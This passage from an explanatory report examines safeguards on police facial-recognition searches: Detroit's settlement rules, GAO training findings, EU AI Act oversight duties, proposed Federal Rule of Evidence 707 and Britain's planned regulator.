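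Fewer searches also mean fewer correct leads. At the 2023 rate, 100 searches would have produced about 40 leads, compared with one in 2025. Nobody knows how many of the 40 would have been right, or how many of those suspects detectives would have found without a search. The department says it has no figures on how often a search has led to an arrest or conviction. Citywide crime figures would not show the loss either. In 2021, a researcher told BridgeDetroit that searches amounted to only about 1 per cent of the city's violent crimes.

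The record of wrongful arrests also can't establish whether the new rules work. The city's three known cases date from before the rules, but police have made only 38 searches since the start of 2024. Even if one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about a two-in-three chance of seeing none in 38 searches. Wrongful arrests can also take years to become public.

The best available measure of whether officers' conduct has changed would be the share of arrests after a face match that independent evidence supported. The settlement required the police to establish this for past cases by auditing every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a lead between February 2017 and August 2023. A spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the department had completed the audit but could not immediately provide a summary. Repeating the audit on newer cases would show whether the rules changed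 what officers do with a match, but it might take years because there are so few leads.

### Training as a condition of access

Detroit's settlement also requires training. Detectives must learn that a match is not an identification, that studies have found lower accuracy for people with darker skin, how a search works, and which features of a photograph affect it. An officer who requests a search must affirm that they have taken the course, but the settlement does not require a test on what it taught.

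The examiners who compare the faces receive separate training. Officials told the police board in April 2025 that it lasts three days, according to Ziyad's live notes in *Board of Police Commissioners* (2025). Towler and colleagues tested a three-day British course and found no clear improvement on images typical of police casework. Detectives may gain more from learning the rules, since British inspectors found that some officers did not know a match was only intelligence.

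The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the United States Congress, reviewed seven law-enforcement agencies that used outside face-search services between October 2019 and March 2022. Its report, *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), found that none of the seven required training at first. The six with usable records made about 60,000 searches before introducing any requirement. At the FBI, 10 of the 196 people who had used one service had completed face-recognition training, although officials had told the bureau's ethics and privacy staff that training was required for certain users.

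Some staff may have taken a course voluntarily, so untrained people did not necessarily run all 60,000 searches. The GAO also did not measure how many searches led to mistakes, so its figures show that a safeguard was missing but not how much harm resulted.

All the agencies accepted the GAO's recommendations, and the GAO has since closed seven of the ten. The FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023. Immigration and Customs Enforcement went further in June 2024 by giving accounts for the search service Clearview AI only to trained staff, with a yearly check. This rule is harder to evade than Detroit's affirmation, because an untrained person cannot log in. Customs and Border Protection let its two services lapse and told staff to stop using them, but also introduced a compulsory course for anyone who might later use such a service.

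The GAO closed its recommendation to the FBI because the bureau had a new policy. The GAO's follow-up includes no new count of trained users and no comparison of their decisions before and after training. The three recommendations that remain open concern privacy.

### European duties that are not yet in force

The European Union's AI Act contains both training and oversight duties. As adopted in 2024, it required organisations that use AI to do what they could to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use a system sensibly and recognise its risks. The Act didn't specify a curriculum or a test, so an agency could meet such a duty with a general talk about AI, although general warnings had mixed results in the experiments.

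The duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many that police use, are more specific. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and disregard an output. Organisations must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone by their face, two such people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers may exempt the police if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

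Separate review is important because a reviewer who knows the first answer tends to move towards it. In Detroit, a second examiner and a supervisor must also approve each lead, but the directive does not require the first examiner's choice to be hidden from them.

Little evidence can exist yet on whether the high-risk duties work. In July 2026, an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act separately restricts live face recognition in public places. Eurasia Review notes that these restrictions forbid decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a live system's output. As in Detroit before 2023, the word "solely" does not settle how much a line-up adds to that output.

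### Evidence that nobody in court can explain

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness to show that an opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. It is unclear whether this test applies when an operator who "pressed the button" presents a program's output. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to that output.

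The advisory committee responsible for the evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, with the Justice Department opposed, according to the law firm Proskauer. A year later the committee decided not to proceed for now, a decision its chair explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The committee will study a revised draft further, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) mentions a small conference on it planned for autumn 2026. Even if the proposal succeeds, it is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

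Critics disagreed about whether the rule is needed. The American Bar Association called it redundant because existing rules cover expert testimony. Some commentators wanted to wait until a problem appeared, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Some also wanted to require an expert every time to prove reliability, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. Under the revised draft, the party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and could rely on other proof only in exceptional circumstances. An investigator's confidence in a familiar program would not be enough. The party offering the output would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

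Rule 707 would do little to prevent arrests like those that followed false face matches. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon, Richardson and Lipps, so no jury heard evidence of the matches. The federal evidence rules do not apply to issuing arrest warrants, and state courts have their own rules. Rule 707 might still affect investigations indirectly if detectives who expected a challenge at trial asked for validation results earlier.

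### Britain's planned regulator

In November 2026, the British government announced a law on police face recognition. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the law would create an independent body that could pause deployments. Police would also have to show independent test results proving that their systems do not discriminate by age, gender or race.

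Even trained operators cannot tell from a list of candidates that the software errs more often for some groups. A requirement to test the software addresses this problem, but a test is informative only if it uses the threshold and kind of photograph that police use. The government has not said exactly what further checks it will require.

It will also be difficult to tell whether the law works. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from live face recognition, so there is little to compare later figures with. It also plans to offer police a new algorithm in 2027 for searching stored photographs. If wrongful arrests fell after both changes, the cause could be the law, the algorithm or both. Introducing them at different times in different forces would help separate their effects.

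Merseyside Police carried out a required assessment of the data-protection risks of letting officers use face recognition and found about 300,000 custody photographs overdue for deletion. Biometric Update, citing the Liverpool Echo, reports that the force has avoided using the technology because of these photographs. The assessment found a legal problem with the photographs rather than a fault in the model.

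### What strict rules cost

Corroboration takes time, and a dangerous suspect may remain free while police look for it. The investigator in Dillon's case waited six months before applying for a warrant, so requesting Dillon's phone records need not have delayed anything, but after a shooting, a few hours could matter. Detroit's rule on independent evidence has no exception for urgent cases, though officers can still arrest someone if they have that evidence from another source.

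Extra reviewers are practical when there are few searches. Detroit requires five people to approve an arrest that follows a lead: two examiners, their supervisor and two commanders. At British volumes, giving every search a second review of twenty minutes would take about 100,000 hours a year, or the time of some 60 full-time staff. Reviewing only the searches that might lead to an arrest would take much less time.

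If a court requires an expert who can explain a program, and the supplier refuses access to protect commercial secrets, the court may have to exclude a correct result. TrueAllele's maker, for example, at first resisted open inspection of its code. The proposed Rule 707 would apply to whichever side offers the output, so a defendant with an AI analysis that pointed to his innocence would also need an expert, and might not be able to afford one. If courts accepted independent tests more readily, they would exclude fewer correct results, but rare bugs would be harder to discover.

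Finally, people can complete a form without thinking about it. Detroit's form has boxes for further evidence such as fingerprint hits, phone records and witness statements. A tick does not show how strong the evidence is, or whether the witness had already seen the suspect's photograph. The commanders then tick "approved" or "denied". If the department published how often they chose "denied", and why, outsiders could begin to judge whether the commanders weigh the evidence before signing.

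The Detroit Police Department's weekly reports count searches that broke the policy. The department recorded none in the first half of 2023, a period that includes the search that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest.
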